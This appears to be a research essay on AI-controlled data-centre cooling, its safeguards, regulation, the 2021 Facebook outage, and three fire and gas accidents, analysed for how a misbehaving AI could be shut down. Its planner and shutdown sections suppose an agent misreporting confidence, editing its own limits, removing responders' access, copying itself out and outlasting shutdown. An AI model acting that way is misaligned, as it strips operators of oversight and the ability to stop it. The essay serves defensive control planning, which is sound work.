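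Google doesn't describe any of the eight mechanisms as a hardwired interlock, and by its description all of them could be software, apart from the person who uses the override. The local control system can run without the AI, but anyone who can reprogram that system can change the second set of constraints.

### Savings

Direct control improved cooling efficiency by 12% at launch and by around 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao compared the energy used per unit of cooling with a baseline from before AI control. These figures aren't comparable with the 40% from 2016, which came from a test that switched the recommendations on and off. Google had also kept the new system within a narrower operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

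The tests by Luo and colleagues are better evidence that such controllers save energy, although the savings were smaller. The AI and Trane's usual rules controlled the cooling on alternate days for three months, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. Under the AI, the cooling systems used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

Evidence on safety is scarcer. Gamble and Gao say the system operates "safely and dependably" but don't report how often it broke a constraint, switched to the backup rules or prompted an operator to intervene.

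### Newer controllers, real and simulated

Some later controllers have run real cooling systems. The most recent example covered here is the pilot by Phaidra, CoreWeave, Nvidia and Applied Digital. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* also cites a 2025 deployment by Zhan and colleagues in a production data centre, which saved 14% to 21% of energy. Their controller used offline reinforcement learning, so it learned from past records and did not have to experiment on the cooling system.

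Learned controllers have less of a track record with liquid cooling. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) says that researchers have often tested them at air-cooled sites, and that operators of the largest supercomputers will probably be reluctant to trust an opaque optimiser.

Language-model agents for liquid cooling are further from production. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) presents a test environment built on a digital twin, or detailed simulation, of the cooling system for Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Frontier supercomputer. AI controllers in the simulation adjust coolant temperature, flow and valves, and the outdoor cooling towers. The best team of reinforcement learning agents kept server temperatures in the desired range 96% of the time, compared with 77% for a rule-based controller modelled on an industry guideline. It also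 used 13% less cooling-tower power. On one larger simulated site, the agents still held temperatures better than the rule-based controller but used about 2% more tower power.

Naug and colleagues then trained language models to copy the agents. The best model outperformed both the rules and the agent it had copied. The models could also explain control actions in plain English, which the researchers hoped would help operators trust the system.

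The explanations are less convincing than the control results. In one example, two groups of servers were each producing about 47 kilowatts of heat and a third about 32. The third group was also the coolest, but it received the largest share of the coolant. The language model's explanation was that the flow was "targeting demand", with an added remark about social benefits in energy-constrained regions. A human expert noted that this didn't explain how the coolant was divided. The explanation also described the temperatures as tolerable, although two of the three exceeded the 40°C limit that LC-Opt uses for scoring. An operator who approved actions based on explanations like this would provide very little oversight.

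*ThermoLLM* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement, in which a language model proposes heating and cooling setpoints for a simulated building every 15 minutes. Separate software checks that each setpoint is within a fixed range. If the model gives an invalid answer or the request to it fails, rule-based control takes over without giving the model a second attempt. This fallback doesn't require the model to detect its own errors.

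*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of research on heating and cooling, recommends giving language models less authority. Under its recommendations, they would explain a controller's actions, translate operators' instructions and suggest slow adjustments, while a physics-based controller with a hard-coded fallback would make the decisions. The review considers direct control by a language model without physics-based guardrails suitable only for research.

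### A controller that can plan

Google built its safeguards for a narrow optimiser that outputs only settings for cooling equipment. The optimiser makes mistakes, but its only objective is to save energy within its limits. A general model working as an operations agent might also read the documentation of its own limits, write to other systems and pursue a plan over several days.

Some of the eight mechanisms would be less effective against such an agent. A confidence score isn't much use if the agent can misreport it. Monitoring for broken limits could miss a series of permitted settings that together leave the plant with too little spare capacity. Human override depends on someone noticing a problem, and the agent might be writing the reports that the operators read.

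A planner differs from an optimiser partly in degree. Software that scores 100,000 candidates every few minutes already searches for gaps in its limits, but it will use a gap only if that appears to save energy. A planner could use one for some other purpose, or look for a way around the cooling interface. No published account of Google's system or the later controllers describes anything like this happening, so the concern is based on what general agents can do elsewhere.

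Local limits such as range checks apply to every command, regardless of its source or how clever it is. Independent protection layers in chemical plants rely on the same principle. Some cooling research also suggests that correcting a controller's actions works better than training it to behave safely. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a method that first trained a controller to imitate existing behaviour and then corrected its unsafe actions. This method broke temperature limits much less often than one that relied on penalties during training.

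This reply is persuasive for any harm that the limits cover, but writing complete limits is difficult. Luo and colleagues needed 59 constraints on the controller's actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. Facility managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable but found it very hard to list every unacceptable one in advance. Some combinations of constraints left the controller with no permitted action. Others were so tight that both the AI and the ordinary rules broke them, and the team had to revise them.

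The agent must also be unable to change the limits. During the live tests, people several times changed the software that read the AI's actions and sent commands to the equipment. An operations agent might be asked to help with this kind of routine engineering work, which would give it the "reprogram" degree of access to the check on its own behaviour. An agent could also get looser limits without that access, by building a good record, because Google said that it would widen the AI's operating range as the technology matured.

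### The December 2025 guidance

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the main government advice on this subject. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. It is for operators of critical infrastructure and uses NIST's definition of operational technology, which includes building controls.

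The agencies state that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. They consider these models too unreliable, partly because they tend to invent plausible but false information. For other uses, the agencies advise operators to limit an AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices.

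Under the guidance, operators should have mechanisms to return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. They should set thresholds for switching back to non-AI systems, and their safety and incident plans should include ways to bypass or replace the AI. They should also keep staff in practice, since people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. Google's published design includes a fallback to traditional automation, because on-site rules take over when the AI stops. Gamble and Gao don't discuss whether staff could run the plant by hand if the rules failed too.

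CISA and its partners also prefer designs in which the OT network sends data out and the AI has no persistent way back in. Google's 2016 system, which only gave advice, fits this guidance better than its replacement, which controls cooling from the cloud and so needs some inbound path for its commands.

Human approval is hard to combine with the speed that makes AI control attractive, because nobody could properly review each setpoint in the few seconds the 2026 pilot took to respond. People can instead approve the limits in advance and watch for trouble, which is roughly what Google's operators do. The guidance allows for this by suggesting safety thresholds and independent sensor readings as points at which a person steps in, but it is voluntary.

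### Whether the law requires a manual fallback

None of the AI laws examined here currently requires data centre operators to be able to switch AI-controlled equipment back to manual control. Older industry-specific rules may require manual controls for other reasons.

The EU's AI Act comes closest. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to override it and stop it "in a safe state". This doesn't quite require them to keep the plant running by hand afterwards. The requirement also doesn't apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses in areas such as critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already subject to EU safety legislation, the date is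 2 August 2028.

AI systems that optimise cooling may never be classed as high-risk. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines class an infrastructure AI system as high-risk only if it directly protects against physical harm or property damage and its operator is a designated "critical entity". They exclude systems that only optimise performance, efficiency or cost. Most systems in use before December 2027 would also be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

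The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, classes an AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk. An AI that shuts off coolant after a leak might also qualify, because it too protects equipment from damage. A controller that only reduces energy costs probably wouldn't, even though a serious mistake could overheat the servers.

MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that the state's original bill required operators of critical infrastructure to be able to disable an AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". Legislators removed that provision. The law they passed, reproduced in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the operator can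 write after deploying the AI.

The Ohio General Assembly's bill *Am. H. B. No. 392* would likewise require risk management policies for critical infrastructure under AI control. California's SB 1011 would have gone further, though only for electricity and gas utilities. It would have required them to let qualified staff override or modify automated decisions, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026). The bill's sponsor had it moved to the inactive file on 28 May 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB1011*, 2026).

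## Door access during the Facebook outage of 2021

Manual control is the last fallback in most of these designs, and it requires someone to reach the equipment. On 4 October 2021, engineers at Facebook, the company now called Meta, lost remote access to all their data centres at once and had to send people there. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) reports that the outage lasted about six hours. It had nothing to do with AI, and an initial statement from Facebook (2021) ruled out malicious activity, but it is relevant here because the engineers' repair tools failed along with the network.

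### How one command disconnected the data centres

Facebook's data centres exchange data over a backbone, a private network of tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable. Engineers often take parts of it offline for maintenance. In a fuller account the next day, Facebook (2021) wrote that one of these maintenance jobs included a command meant to assess available backbone capacity. The command instead took down every connection, cutting the data centres off from one another and from the internet.

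Facebook had an audit tool that was supposed to check such commands and stop dangerous ones, much as an interlock stops a machine, but a bug kept it from stopping this one. Fred Cohen, a security researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, argued that all tools have bugs, so no single act should have such large consequences. Johnny Young, another expert in the article, pointed out that an intruder could apparently have done the same thing on purpose. Both criticisms seem fair, though Facebook declined to tell the magazine more about the tool.

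Another safeguard worked as designed and made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller facilities ran its name servers, which translate a name such as facebook.com into a numeric address. If a name server lost contact with the data centres, it stopped announcing its location to the rest of the internet, because losing contact normally meant that its connection was faulty. This rule is sensible when one site has a problem, but the whole backbone was down, so every site stopped announcing its name servers at once. The servers were still running, but the rest of the internet could not reach them.

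The engineers then found that they couldn't connect remotely. Large operators usually have an out-of-band network, a separate route to their equipment for when the main network fails. Facebook's was down too, and the company has not explained why. The loss of the name servers also broke many of the internal tools that engineers normally use to investigate an outage. This was a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several protections people had counted as independent.

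With only physical access left, Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, where entry was slow because the buildings are designed to be hard to get into. The hardware inside is designed to be hard to modify, even for someone standing next to it. It took extra time to activate the "secure access protocols" that let people in and let them work on the machines. Facebook hasn't published how much of the six-hour outage this took.

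Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return to normal after the backbone was restored could have endangered equipment, including electrical systems. The engineers brought services back gradually, using experience from drills in which they had taken whole regions offline, though none of those drills had simulated the loss of the backbone.

### What the press reported about badges

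Journalists, whose sources were mostly unnamed employees, reported that Facebook's staff couldn't fix the outage because their badges no longer opened the doors. This is the best-known story about the outage, but Facebook's two posts don't mention badges.

On the day of the outage, Sheera Frenkel of the New York Times posted that, according to a Facebook employee, colleagues couldn't enter buildings to assess the outage. The newspaper's report, which Frenkel co-wrote and the NZ Herald republished, said that badges failed at office buildings and conference rooms and that security engineers couldn't get to "server areas". It also quoted an internal memo that listed security systems among the affected tools. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Facebook begins recovery after major outage kicks users offline* cited a source who described badge trouble at offices. OPB's *Facebook, WhatsApp, Instagram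 suffer worldwide outage* (2021) placed the reported trouble at the company's campus in Menlo Park, California.

Some evidence suggests that the doors still opened for at least some people. SFist's *Facebook Employee ID Badges Weren't Even Working, So They Couldn't Get In* (2021) noted that people claiming to be Facebook employees had posted that their badges worked. Krebs on Security (2021) published a second-hand account from the recovery effort, in which remote staff couldn't undo the faulty update and people with access to the buildings had access problems of their own.

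The claim became stronger as others repeated it. Communications of the ACM, citing news reports, wrote that engineers could not physically enter the data centres. The network engineer Warren Kumari had already objected to this reading on a mailing list for network operators. In *Disaster Recovery Process*, Kumari (2021) argued that a few employees being locked out of an office did not show that a data centre was locked, that nobody could get in, or that the recovery suffered. He added that important buildings have guards with keys or with cards that work without the central system. Kumari was reasoning from general practice and gave no inside information, but he was right to distinguish a locked office from a locked data centre.

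Badges probably failed at some offices. Of the reports here, only the one about "server areas" comes close to showing that they failed at a data centre, and it doesn't identify the site or explain what kept the engineers out. The delay that Facebook confirmed came from security measures working as intended.

### How an electronic door decides

An electronic door system has three main parts. A reader by the door takes a badge number, a PIN or a fingerprint. A door controller, usually in a locked cabinet nearby, receives the reading and operates the lock. A central server holds the list of who may go where. Depending on the design, either the controller or the server determines whether the door should unlock.

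In a centralised system, the controller sends each reading to the server and waits for a reply. An industry source quoted in SDM Magazine's *Building the Architecture* says these systems tend to be cheaper, but that if the computer breaks, "you lose your entire system all in one shot". Another source in the article thinks most installations have the controllers make the decision and connect them to a host computer. The US Department of Defense's current design criteria, *Electronic Security Systems* (2025), describe this second arrangement. Each controller has its own processor and memory, so it can keep admitting people when the link to the server is down. UFGS, an older set of US government model specifications, requires controllers to do this using a downloaded copy of the database.

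The copy starts to go out of date as soon as the link fails. *UFC 4-021-02NF* describes two effects, which are in the second and third rows of this table:

| Decision at the door | When the controller can't reach the server |
|---|---|
| Admit someone on the stored list | Still works |
| Admit someone added since the last update | The controller may refuse them |
| Refuse someone removed since the last update | The controller still admits them |
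| Unlock the entrance for business hours | Should still work if the controller holds the schedule |
| Let someone leave | Should not depend on the controller or the server |

The fourth row is based on an example in the Security Industry Association's *RISE Resource 11* (2024), in which the controller unlocks a building's entrance each morning and locks it each evening.

The second row matters most in an emergency, because the person who can fix the problem may work at another site and not be on the door's list. The third row matters if the emergency involves an insider. *UFC 4-021-02NF* calls for redundant communication links in high-security areas that can't tolerate these gaps, but a single event can disable both a main link and its backup, as the Facebook outage did.

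If Facebook's office door controllers stored lists of valid badges, losing the backbone should not have stopped existing badges from working. The reported failures would make more sense if the doors relied on a distant server to check badges, or if the local controllers depended on some other service that was down. Facebook has published nothing that would show which setup it used.

Networked doors also raise security concerns. Mission Critical Magazine includes card readers among the data centre systems that outsiders might use to gather information or affect operations. A controller with a stored access list can work without the network, but the server can change that list while the controller is connected.

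### Free exit and controlled entry

A door meant for containment has to let people out in a fire. At an AI facility, a door can stop someone from carrying out hardware or data, such as a drive holding a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but it can't stop software from leaving over a network. A lock that opens in both directions when the power fails lets staff out but also lets outsiders in.

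Much of this conflict disappears if the designer treats entry and exit separately. iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022), by a door-code specialist at a lock maker, explains that US model codes for special locks require "free egress (not free access)". An electric strike, the part of the door frame that holds the latch, controls entry only, because the inside handle works without it. The Construction Specifier explains that, in most cases, someone outside with a key can still get in while the strike is locked. The US fire door standard requires fail-secure strikes on fire-rated doors, and the security rules favour them too.

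Some locks can only be fail-secure, but they still let people inside leave freely. NIH's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020) describes a push bar with a latch that electricity can hold open during the day. If the power fails, the latch springs out and locks the door, but anyone inside can still push the bar and leave.

Magnetic locks are harder to reconcile with containment because a power cut unlocks the door from both sides. The US Department of Defense calls these locks "the designer's last choice". Where they are used, the department requires exit buttons and switches in the door's exit hardware to cut the magnet's power directly, as well as send a signal to the door system. This hardwired interlock lets people out even if the controller has crashed. The release during a fire alarm still depends on software, as it did in the 2006 criteria.

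According to the criteria, prisons, hospitals and some other high-security facilities are exempt from the US rule that most exit doors unlock automatically in a fire. If an AI developer sought a similar exemption, the added security would not justify the risk of trapping people in a building where suppression gas can fill a room. Doors that control entry but let anyone leave already provide most of the security benefit.

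A vestibule with two doors adds control over who comes in. In the military version, a person opens the outer door with a badge and waits for it to close behind them. They enter a PIN or give a fingerprint at the inner door, which opens only if the outer door is secure and the sensors haven't detected a second person slipping in. Guards watch by video intercom and can open the inner door manually if someone needs help. If this override worked only through the door server, it would fail with the server, so the guards also need a key or a separately wired switch. The SL5 proposal for frontier AI facilities, covered in a later section, also includes vestibules.

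None of this can stop someone from leaving. The Department of Defense allows badge readers at exits to record who leaves, but they must never prevent anyone from getting out. The doors can sound an alarm, and a guard outside can question the person or search a bag. When dozens of people leave at once during an evacuation, probably only the guards can still tell an employee from a thief.

### Entry, communications and tools for responders

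People who have to stop an AI system need access to the building, a way to talk to one another and working tools, and none of these should depend on the system they are stopping. Facebook's staff had trouble with all three. They couldn't use the company's internal messaging platform, and some struggled to make calls on work phones. According to the New York Times report, some employees switched to LinkedIn, Zoom and Discord.

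Jeff Shultz, another engineer in Kumari's mailing-list discussion, recommended keeping physical keys to controlled rooms somewhere the same door system doesn't lock, and having a local fallback for the doors if the internet fails. Jared Mauch recommended printed contact lists, a backup conference line that staff actually test, and a plan for when the nearest person with access is ill or on holiday. He added that most out-of-band systems rely on the internet, so they may fail when it does.

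Mechanical keys are more important at an AI facility because of the possibility of deliberate interference. A door controller with a stored list would still admit responders if the server crashed, but not if someone, or an AI system with the right permissions, had first used the server to remove their names. A mechanical key or a guard with authority to open the door would avoid this problem. Responders would also need to communicate outside the company's chat system if an AI agent could read it.

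Meta's later engineering work shows how hard it is to keep emergency tools independent. Meta (2022) described BellJar, a test environment in which nearly everything except the basic operating system is broken unless engineers allow it. Engineers first practise restarting their service with every other system available, then gradually remove access until only what the service needs is left. Many engineers found dependencies they hadn't known about. In some cases, a security check had made emergency tools depend on Meta's web front end. Name servers were a recurring problem because engineers forgot that looking up a name requires a network, so Meta has been changing many tools to accept numeric addresses.

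Meta also distributes its emergency "killswitches", which turn off software features, as configuration settings. If they all go through a common system, a killswitch can arrive only when that system is working, so Meta recommends building separate emergency delivery. An AI developer would have the same problem if its stop command were a setting on the cluster that ran the AI.

Shutdown drills exposed a related fault. @Scale's *The Evolution of Disaster Recovery at Meta* (2023) describes exercises in which engineers shut down every server in a region, a group of data centre buildings that can draw up to 150 megawatts. In the first version, the orchestrator, the software that starts and stops services, acted on its own shutdown signal and stopped while some of the services it was supposed to stop were still running. Meta fixed this by making the orchestrator's core services not act on such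 signals. This works for an orchestrator that people trust, but it would be risky if an AI that responders wanted to stop controlled the orchestrator. The responders would then need a way to shut down the orchestrator from outside.

Independent tools have already helped in a real incident. @Scale (2026) reports that when faulty code kept one of Meta's schedulers from starting, engineers used a separate recovery container to disable the code and bring the scheduler back. They then found that the scheduler had come to rely on a service managed by another scheduler, which no one had noticed. Meta's software changes constantly, so one successful test provides little evidence about the following year. BellJar tests can run on each new release before it goes into use.

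These tests check for accidental dependencies. They can show that a recovery tool works when everything else is down, but they can't rule out that an AI with access to the tool's code has changed it. Ruling that out also requires keeping the tool and its credentials where the AI can't modify them.

Meta now also tests sudden power loss. Its *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes cutting power to large production regions, including ones that run AI workloads, without preparing the servers first. Engineers worked up to this by testing on replicas and small new regions. The drills are meant to prepare for accidents, but they also make it easier to cut power deliberately (the next section covers doing so on site), because operators who know they can recover have less reason to hesitate.

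Bisnow pointed out that the 2021 repair required engineers at a data centre in Santa Clara, while the industry was planning for fewer people on site. Facebook judged that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery, which seems right for a rare network outage. That trade-off is harder to defend at a frontier AI facility, where strong doors protect the model's weights from theft but could also delay the people sent to shut the model down. Keeping a few authorised people inside at all hours would avoid much of that delay without weakening the doors, but it would mean trusting those people with more access.

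## Fire suppression and power cut-off in three data centre accidents

Meta's engineers choose when to run a power drill, and they don't have to deal with a fire at the same time. In a real emergency, alarms, fire-suppression gas, fans and backup power may all have activated automatically before anyone decides to switch the computers off. Three accidents, none caused by an AI system or an attacker, show how these systems affect one another: a gas release at a Microsoft data centre in Ireland in 2017, a fire at OVHcloud's site in Strasbourg, France, in 2021, and a fire at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon in 2025.

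### What a fire panel controls

A fire alarm panel monitors its detectors over dedicated wiring, separate from the building's data network. Modern detectors send digital messages over this wiring, so the panel can identify which one has sensed smoke. If a wire breaks, the panel shows a fault, which looks different from a fire alarm. The panel's batteries typically last about a day without mains power.

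The panel's relays sound the sirens, stop fans, release doors and, in some buildings, cut power to a room. A separate circuit opens the valve on the gas cylinders. These links are usually hardwired, so they still work if the BMS crashes. Technicians normally disconnect or lock off the gas valve before they work on the system.

Inert gas puts out a fire by lowering the oxygen in a room, so it has to stay there at a high enough concentration. Moving air would dilute it or carry it away. The panel therefore stops the air-handling fans and closes the dampers, which are flaps in the ducts. In an air-cooled server room, this also stops the cooling.

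Networking fire panels lets panels in several buildings share alarms, lets the BMS display them, and lets a technician diagnose a fault without travelling to the site. These uses need only the "read" degree of access, but some panels also accept commands or new programming over the same connection. CISA has published advisories about networked fire panels with flaws that could let an intruder operate the panel remotely or disable it. The panel's wiring checks wouldn't reveal a changed program because every circuit would still be intact, so the panel could show no fault even if smoke no longer released the gas.

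### The gas release at Microsoft's data centre

On 29 September 2017, technicians were doing routine maintenance on the fire suppression system at a data centre in Microsoft's North Europe region, in Dublin, when inert gas escaped into part of the building, although nothing was burning. Microsoft called the release "unexpected" in its incident report, which Sverdlik (2017) reproduced in *Microsoft Says Azure Outage Caused by Accidental Fire-Suppression Gas Release*. The release triggered an automatic shutdown of the air handling units, "as designed for containment and safety".

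Staff restarted the air handling units after 35 minutes. By then, parts of the affected zone had overheated, and some machines had automatically shut down or restarted to avoid damage. The temperature soon returned to normal, but the machines that had stopped abruptly needed more work. DatacenterDynamics' *Fire suppression accident causes Microsoft Azure outage* reports that the disruption lasted nearly seven hours, from 13:27 to 20:15 UTC. It affected 13 cloud services. Microsoft said that customers who had spread duplicate machines across separate hardware clusters would not have noticed.

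Apart from the gas release, the automatic steps worked as intended. The fire system stopped the fans to contain the gas, and the servers shut down to prevent heat damage. A maintenance accident thus caused a computer outage without anyone using the cluster manager or opening a breaker. An assessment of who can switch off a data centre's servers should therefore include whoever can set off its fire suppression.

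Heat would be a poor way to stop an AI on purpose, because only some of the machines in the Dublin zone shut down, at times nobody chose.

### Why a data centre has no single plug

A data centre has several sources of power so that one can take over when another fails. The Strasbourg site had two high-voltage feeds from the grid, diesel generators for when both feeds failed, and rooms full of lead-acid batteries to supply power while the generators started. The servers drew power from these sources through uninterruptible power supplies, which switch between grid and battery power quickly enough to keep the servers running.

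The backup power equipment can't distinguish a power failure from a deliberate cut. If someone disconnects the grid, the batteries take over at once and the generators start. To remove all power, responders have to block the generators, disconnect the grid, and then either isolate the batteries or wait for them to run down.

BEA-RI's *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), the French government's investigation of the Strasbourg fire, shows how long this can take without preparation. (BEA-RI is the French bureau that investigates industrial accidents.)

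### The Strasbourg fire

The alarm sounded at 00:35 on 10 March 2021. Two minutes later a guard found thick black smoke on the ground floor of SBG2, one of five buildings on the site. Fires had started almost simultaneously in an uninterruptible power supply and in its batteries, which were in a different room. BEA-RI could not establish the cause. Technicians had worked on the power supply the previous morning, and a sensor on it had recorded an unexplained rise in humidity, but investigators could not link either to the fire.

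The smoke detectors worked, and everyone got out. But OVHcloud had not fitted automatic suppression in any of the five buildings, so the detectors could only raise the alarm. BEA-RI notes that an automatic system can put water on a fire before anyone has cut the power, without exposing people to electrocution. The firefighters who arrived at 00:59 saw electric arcs in the power room and could not use large amounts of water until the electricity was off.

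| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:58 | Someone gives the order to cut the site's power |
| 01:13 | OVHcloud staff cut the backup supplies to SBG2 |
| 01:28 | Staff cut the backup supplies to the three other buildings in use |
| 01:50 | The grid operator disconnects the site |
| 02:14 | SBG2 is completely ablaze and still has live current |
| 02:30 | BEA-RI's estimate of when the site became electrically safe |
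| 03:28 | From this time, according to the account of the fire service's response, the site has no current |

Carrying out the order therefore took between 92 and 150 minutes. BEA-RI gives both end times without reconciling them. The later time may only be when the fire service confirmed the power was off.

BEA-RI found several reasons for the delay. The site had no main cut-off that was easy to reach in a fire. The substations that fed the buildings were close to the flames, so the grid operator's crew could not use them. The generators would start automatically whatever else was happening, so staff had to disable them before the grid went off. Nobody knew how long the batteries would last, and they ran for about 20 minutes after the other sources were gone. No emergency procedure set out these steps in advance.

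The grid operator eventually cut the supply remotely, at a substation upstream of the site. This complicates the case for keeping safety equipment off networks, because a remote command worked when nobody could safely reach the local switches. But the grid operator sent the command to its own equipment, so control of OVHcloud's systems would not by itself have given an intruder or an AI control of that breaker.

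The delay was one of several problems. SBG2's floors were made of treated wood, the building had openings that let in outside air to cool the servers, and smoke reached detectors on every floor within 15 minutes. BEA-RI also found the water supply inadequate, although it doubted that a better one would have saved the building. The fire injured no one, but it destroyed SBG2 and four of the 12 rooms in SBG1, and about 3.6 million websites were unavailable at the worst point.

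OVH (2022) replied to the investigators that no regulation had required automatic suppression, and that the industry's fire safety guide came out ten years after OVH designed SBG2. It still committed to installing suppression at every site that lacked it. It also wrote new procedures for cutting power quickly, revised its electrical documents so that firefighters could follow them, and began work on remote cut-offs for individual zones. OVH didn't specify in its letter whether these cut-offs would be wired switches at a safe distance or commands sent over a network. The two would offer very different protection against someone who had taken over the building's computers.

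Another of OVH's changes introduces the kind of link that caused trouble in Dublin. The company is fitting its ventilation with fire-resistant louvres that close when detectors sense a fire, to seal the rooms and limit the oxygen. This is a sensible response to how quickly smoke spread through the building, but a false alarm could now interrupt cooling air to working servers.

### The emergency power-off switch

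Some computer rooms have an emergency power-off switch, usually a covered button near the exit, that opens the breakers feeding the room's computers, disconnects the backup batteries and stops the room's own cooling. It normally acts through dedicated wiring, so software can't override it unless a programmable controller sits between the button and the breakers.

Article 645 of the US National Electrical Code requires a disconnect of this kind in rooms wired under its more relaxed rules for computer equipment. Operators can avoid the requirement by following the ordinary wiring rules. Since 2011 the code has also allowed some critical sites to omit the switch if they have an approved procedure for cutting power and ventilation, qualified staff on site at all hours, and suitable fire detection and suppression.

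Many operators prefer not to have the power cut-off switch because a single mistaken press can shut down an entire room, and people have confused these buttons with door releases. This objection is reasonable for ordinary hosting. However, it also means that the sites with the most to lose from an interruption, which would include a frontier AI facility, have the strongest incentive to avoid a quick cut-off.

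The code's alternative to a button is to have trained people on site with an approved procedure, which could serve an AI facility nearly as well. Strasbourg had two technicians and a guard on duty, and BEA-RI credits them with raising the alarm quickly. But they had no accessible site-wide switch, no procedure, and no simple way to make the site electrically safe.

### The Daejeon fire

South Korea's National Information Resources Service runs computer systems for government departments. Its Daejeon centre opened in 2005 with a separate battery room in the basement. A former official interviewed for a government review, the National AI Strategy Committee's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), said the centre began putting batteries in its server rooms after it introduced a cloud system in 2012 and first used lithium batteries in 2014. *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (Talib,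 2025) reports that some batteries were within 60 centimetres of live servers. A fire at a private data centre in 2022 alerted managers to the danger, and in 2025 contractors were moving the batteries back to the basement.

One of those batteries caught fire at about 20:15 on 26 September 2025. (Talib places it in the basement, but the committee's timeline has the fire starting in a fifth-floor computer room.) The next day a vice minister said that workers had already disconnected the battery from the power, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Proactive Shutdown to Safeguard Information Systems*. But state auditors later found that unregistered subcontractors had dismantled the battery racks without fully cutting the power or properly insulating the cable ends, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026). The auditors presumed that sparks between two racks started the fire.

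Daejeon had automatic fire suppression, which Strasbourg lacked. The gas system activated but had little effect because lithium batteries produce their own oxygen as they burn, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Restored*. Water would have cooled the batteries, but the centre's staff asked firefighters not to spray it on the equipment. A fire official also told the newspaper that they held back because these were "national resources". The temperature in the room reached 160°C, and the fire destroyed all 384 battery packs.

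The centre's fire manual called for staff to cut power to the computer room and bring waterproof sheets before firefighters arrived. The auditors found that the staff had done neither. Power to the burning room went off at 23:02, nearly three hours after the fire began.

The fire had also stopped the cooling from working properly, so staff shut down all the centre's systems between 02:50 and 06:20 to keep the remaining servers from overheating. The Asia Business Daily reported in *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway* that the fire had directly damaged only 96 of the 647 systems in the government's first count. Staff had shut down the other 551, or 85%, as a precaution. The final count of affected systems was 709, and restoring them all took 95 days. Talib adds that a government storage service permanently lost about 858 terabytes because it had no off-site backup.

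Five months before the fire, an official refused a planned inspection by the national fire agency because the server rooms were a security zone, according to audit findings reported in *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (The Korea Times, 2026). The inspectors might have noticed the danger. Meanwhile, subcontractors were working in those rooms, and the centre had not checked whether they were registered for electrical work. A frontier AI facility would have stronger reasons to restrict access, so it would need to clear fire inspectors in advance. Otherwise, the rules that protect a model's weights could also keep inspectors from finding faults in the equipment meant to shut the model down.

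### Is an AI in a data centre easy to shut down?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a US non-profit that argues for halting the development of the most advanced AI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by three of its researchers (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), lists technical measures that governments might use to do this, including off-switches built into chips. An appendix covers emergencies, such as an AI acting on its own against its operators' wishes. Barnett et al. write that shutting down such a system is "relatively technically straightforward" if it is contained to data centres.

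Barnett and colleagues use "relatively" to compare this case with an AI that has spread to personal computers, where they aren't sure that a shutdown would be possible at all. The options they suggest researching for that case include switching off parts of the electricity grid. Shutting down a few buildings with known addresses is plainly easier. But Barnett and colleagues make this claim in a single sentence, and they don't describe the steps or estimate how long they would take.

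The Strasbourg accident is a reason not to read the sentence more strongly. Everyone there wanted the power off, but cutting it still took at least an hour and a half. The backup equipment prolonged the supply by working as designed. An AI that wanted to keep running would benefit from the generators and batteries without tampering with anything.

Most of the obstacles at Strasbourg, including the substations close to the flames, would not arise in a planned shutdown. Staff could walk up to the switchgear, block the generators and open the breakers in a sensible order. They could first stop the AI's programs through the cluster manager, if they still trusted it. Disconnecting the site's data cables would prevent the AI from copying itself elsewhere while the power went down.

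Firefighters also had to know that no live conductor remained anywhere they might spray water, including in the batteries. Stopping an AI model only requires cutting power to the servers running it, and a server stops almost immediately when the breaker feeding it opens, even if the batteries are still charged. The 92 to 150 minutes therefore probably overstates how long OVHcloud would have needed to stop its computers, though BEA-RI did not examine this.

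The Daejeon fire partly supports the reply. Even during the fire, staff shut down hundreds of systems in three and a half hours, presumably taking care to protect the data. An emergency shutdown of an AI could be less careful. But staff did not begin until more than six and a half hours after the fire started, when the cooling had already failed.

That delay points to the difficulty of deciding to cut the power, which also cuts off everyone who relies on the computers. BEA-RI notes that a data centre may have thousands of users, some of them providing vital services. Daejeon's staff didn't cut the power to a burning room in time, even though they had written instructions to do so. Staff would probably find it harder to act on a suspicion that an AI was misbehaving, because they would have no evidence as clear as smoke and a mistaken shutdown would be very expensive.

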